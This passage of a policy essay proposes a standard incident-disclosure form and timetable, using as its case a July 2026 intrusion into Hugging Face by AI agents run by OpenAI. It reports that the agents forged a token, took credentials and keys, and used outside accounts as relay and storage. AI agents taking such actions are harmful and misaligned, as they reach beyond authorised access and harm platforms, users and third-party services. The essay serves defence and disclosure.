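MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in October 2024, lets contributors exchange anonymised reports. Anonymity makes companies more willing to describe embarrassing failures, but it removes the platform's name, which users need to act on a report. The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Because it was designed to compare AI incidents between countries, its criteria cover harm, severity and the people affected, but not file hashes or stolen keys.

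Proposals for incidents involving AI agents focus on causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks developers for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The logs include the agent's standing instructions and records from the software that connects the model to its tools. In July, OpenAI held that evidence, while Hugging Face knew which of its own files and systems the agents had touched. The paper separates what developers should publish by default from what they should keep for investigators. Repositories could do the same by publishing the result of each check and keeping the raw logs in case someone disputes it.

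### The July 2026 intrusion as a completed form

The next table fills in the fields from the public record. Hugging Face published the notice of 16 July and the timeline of 27 July. OpenAI published the statements of 21 and 28 July and the report of 26 August.

| Field | What the public record contains | When it became public | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | First leak from a worker on 11 July at 04:38 UTC; last recovered action on 13 July at 14:14 UTC | End of the window on 27 July; OpenAI's time for the first leak on 26 August | A time before which Hugging Face can rule out access |
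| Systems reached | Dataset workers and several clusters; source control and an internal database; 41 workers and four downloaded code repositories | 16 July; 27 July; 26 August | Names of all the outside services involved |
| Could public files have changed? | Write access to source control; 14 user tokens that allowed changes | 27 July; 26 August | The accounts behind the 14 tokens |
| Revisions checked, and how | Packages and container images matched expected digests | 27 July | A list of the models and datasets checked |
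| Credential types | Cloud and cluster credentials; a key to the private network; messaging and database credentials, and dozens of keys to other companies' services | 16 July; 27 July; 26 August | The companies that issued the keys to outside services |
| Indicators of compromise | Almost none of use to outsiders | Not applicable | Names and hashes of the malicious datasets |
| Identifiers for flaws | CVE-2026-66384, which the agents did not use to reach Hugging Face | Number on 12 August; link to the agents on 26 August | Confirmed numbers for the flaws on the route to Hugging Face |
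| Attribution | OpenAI as operator; GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype as the models | 21 July; prototype's status corrected on 28 July | The prototype's name |
| Open questions | Effect on customer data, answered with five datasets and later with more detail | 16 July; 27 July; 26 August | A current list of what remains unsettled |
| Next update | None announced in the first notice | Not applicable | A date |

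A person who downloaded a public model on 12 July still has no list showing whether Hugging Face checked that revision. Without naming the 14 account holders, Hugging Face could list the commits made through their accounts during the window and state whether the owners had confirmed them.

Another gap concerns the Hub's file storage. According to OpenAI, on 12 July an agent used signing material from Hugging Face's live systems to forge a token, then used the token to download a private file. In its event table, OpenAI describes this as a read token but does not say whether the stolen material could also have produced a token for changing files. If it could not, Hugging Face could remove a serious worry by saying so.

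Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but that the agents obtained one object containing 136 keys. These figures give an idea of how well the defences held, but they are less useful to the owners of the services that those keys open, who need to know which keys the agents obtained.

OpenAI was more helpful about four accounts that its agents had used on other services. On 28 July, it explained that the agents had used one as a relay and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. Naming those two services could have reassured their customers. OpenAI said it would notify the service owners directly.

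### A timetable in three stages

Operators cannot fill in every field on the first day, but an incomplete notice would harm users less than a delayed one. Operators could publish the report in three stages, releasing each fact when it is useful and reasonably safe to disclose.

| Stage | Latest date | Contents | What may wait, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 3 days after the operator confirms the intrusion | Approximate window, systems reached, credential types, whether public files could have changed, open questions, date of next update | Attribution, flaw identifiers and exact revisions, until the technical update; indicators, only while the intruder still has access |
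| Technical update | 14 days after the first notice | Exact window, revisions checked and the method, indicators, an identifier or a reason for each flaw | The name of a product without a fix, until the fix appears or for 45 days at most |
| Final report | 90 days after the first notice | Attribution by layer, conditions for exploiting each flaw, corrections, a list of what the operator withheld | Working attack code and private customers' names, permanently; facts the police asked to keep secret, with a review every 30 days |

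The response to the July intrusion suggests that large companies can meet these dates. Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the last recovered action, and its timeline 11 days later. OpenAI published its report 41 days after the first notice. To follow this timetable, the two companies would have needed to change the contents of their disclosures more than the speed.

The limit in the table comes from CERT/CC, which normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first telling the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. That is a long time if attackers are already using the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives vendors seven days in such cases. A shorter limit would be better where customers can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a function or blocking a server's access to the internet.

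The operator should publish the next update on the date it announced, even if it has learned nothing new. A two-line update saying that the search of dataset revisions will take another week lets a company decide whether to delay its own release. Without it, the company has to keep checking the page or guess how long the search will take.

Readers of the final report also need to know what was deliberately left out. Wijk and colleagues put a statement about OpenAI's redactions on the first page of their investigation, before any findings. An operator could likewise list the fields it left empty and the reason for each, without revealing the missing facts.

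### Objections to fuller reports

Preparing such a report would take money and staff time during a crisis, but most of the fields cover facts that investigators collect anyway. AI has made some of that collection faster. Hugging Face wrote that its AI agents analysed the attacker's log in hours instead of days. Smaller operators have fewer resources. Under Hugging Face's notice, one reader asked whether a team without expensive servers could analyse such an attack, and another replied that four small machines would be enough to run the same model. Neither said they had tried this on a real break-in.

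Checking public files would take the most work, since the Hub has more than 2 million models. But an operator can usually start with commits made during the exposure window, which are easy to find in Git's records. It would need older trusted copies only if the intruder could have rewritten the Git history. A small operator could check its most downloaded models first and publish the share it had checked. The alternative is for users to check the files separately. If 5,000 companies each spent two hours on this, they would spend 10,000 hours in total and still lack the operator's login records.

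Publishing the conditions for exploiting a flaw would help attackers, at least until customers have installed the fix. But this objection to fuller reports hardly applies to dates, credential types or a list of checked revisions, because none of these shows how to get in.

Hugging Face published much of the material that copycats might study. Its timeline quotes the agents' commands, according to noze, and a companion Hugging Face page that replays the attack presents the techniques "as observed". Hugging Face removed live credentials, hostnames and indicators from that page or made them generic. It had to remove the credentials, and some of the hostnames probably belonged to other victims, but it had less reason to leave out the hashes of the malicious datasets.

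Defenders can also use a description that contains no indicators. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the published account to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic was advertising its own product, and it did not show that the rules would have stopped the agents. Even so, its customers could act immediately, which they could not have done with a notice that mentioned only "unauthorised access".

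The hardest objection is that if a claimant can use every later correction as proof that the first notice was misleading, lawyers will advise companies to enter "unknown" in every field. CISA's playbook addresses part of this problem. According to Alston & Bird, the playbook's legal protections include limits on the use of shared information in regulatory enforcement and a rule that sharing does not waive legal privilege. These protections cover information shared through the official channels, so a company that warns the public directly takes a greater legal risk than one that tells only the agency.

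Lawmakers could reduce that difference by protecting early public notices if the company marked what was uncertain and corrected mistakes promptly. The protection should not cover statements the company knew were false. Courts would still have to decide what a company knew on a given day, and a dated form with a label on each entry would give them better evidence than a press release.

A standard form also makes omissions easier to notice. Few readers of an ordinary notice will realise that the exposure window is missing, but most would see an empty line labelled "exposure window". Companies that pay a repository for private hosting could require the form in their contracts without waiting for a new law. If the contracts also required the operator to publish the completed form, people who download models for free would get the same information.
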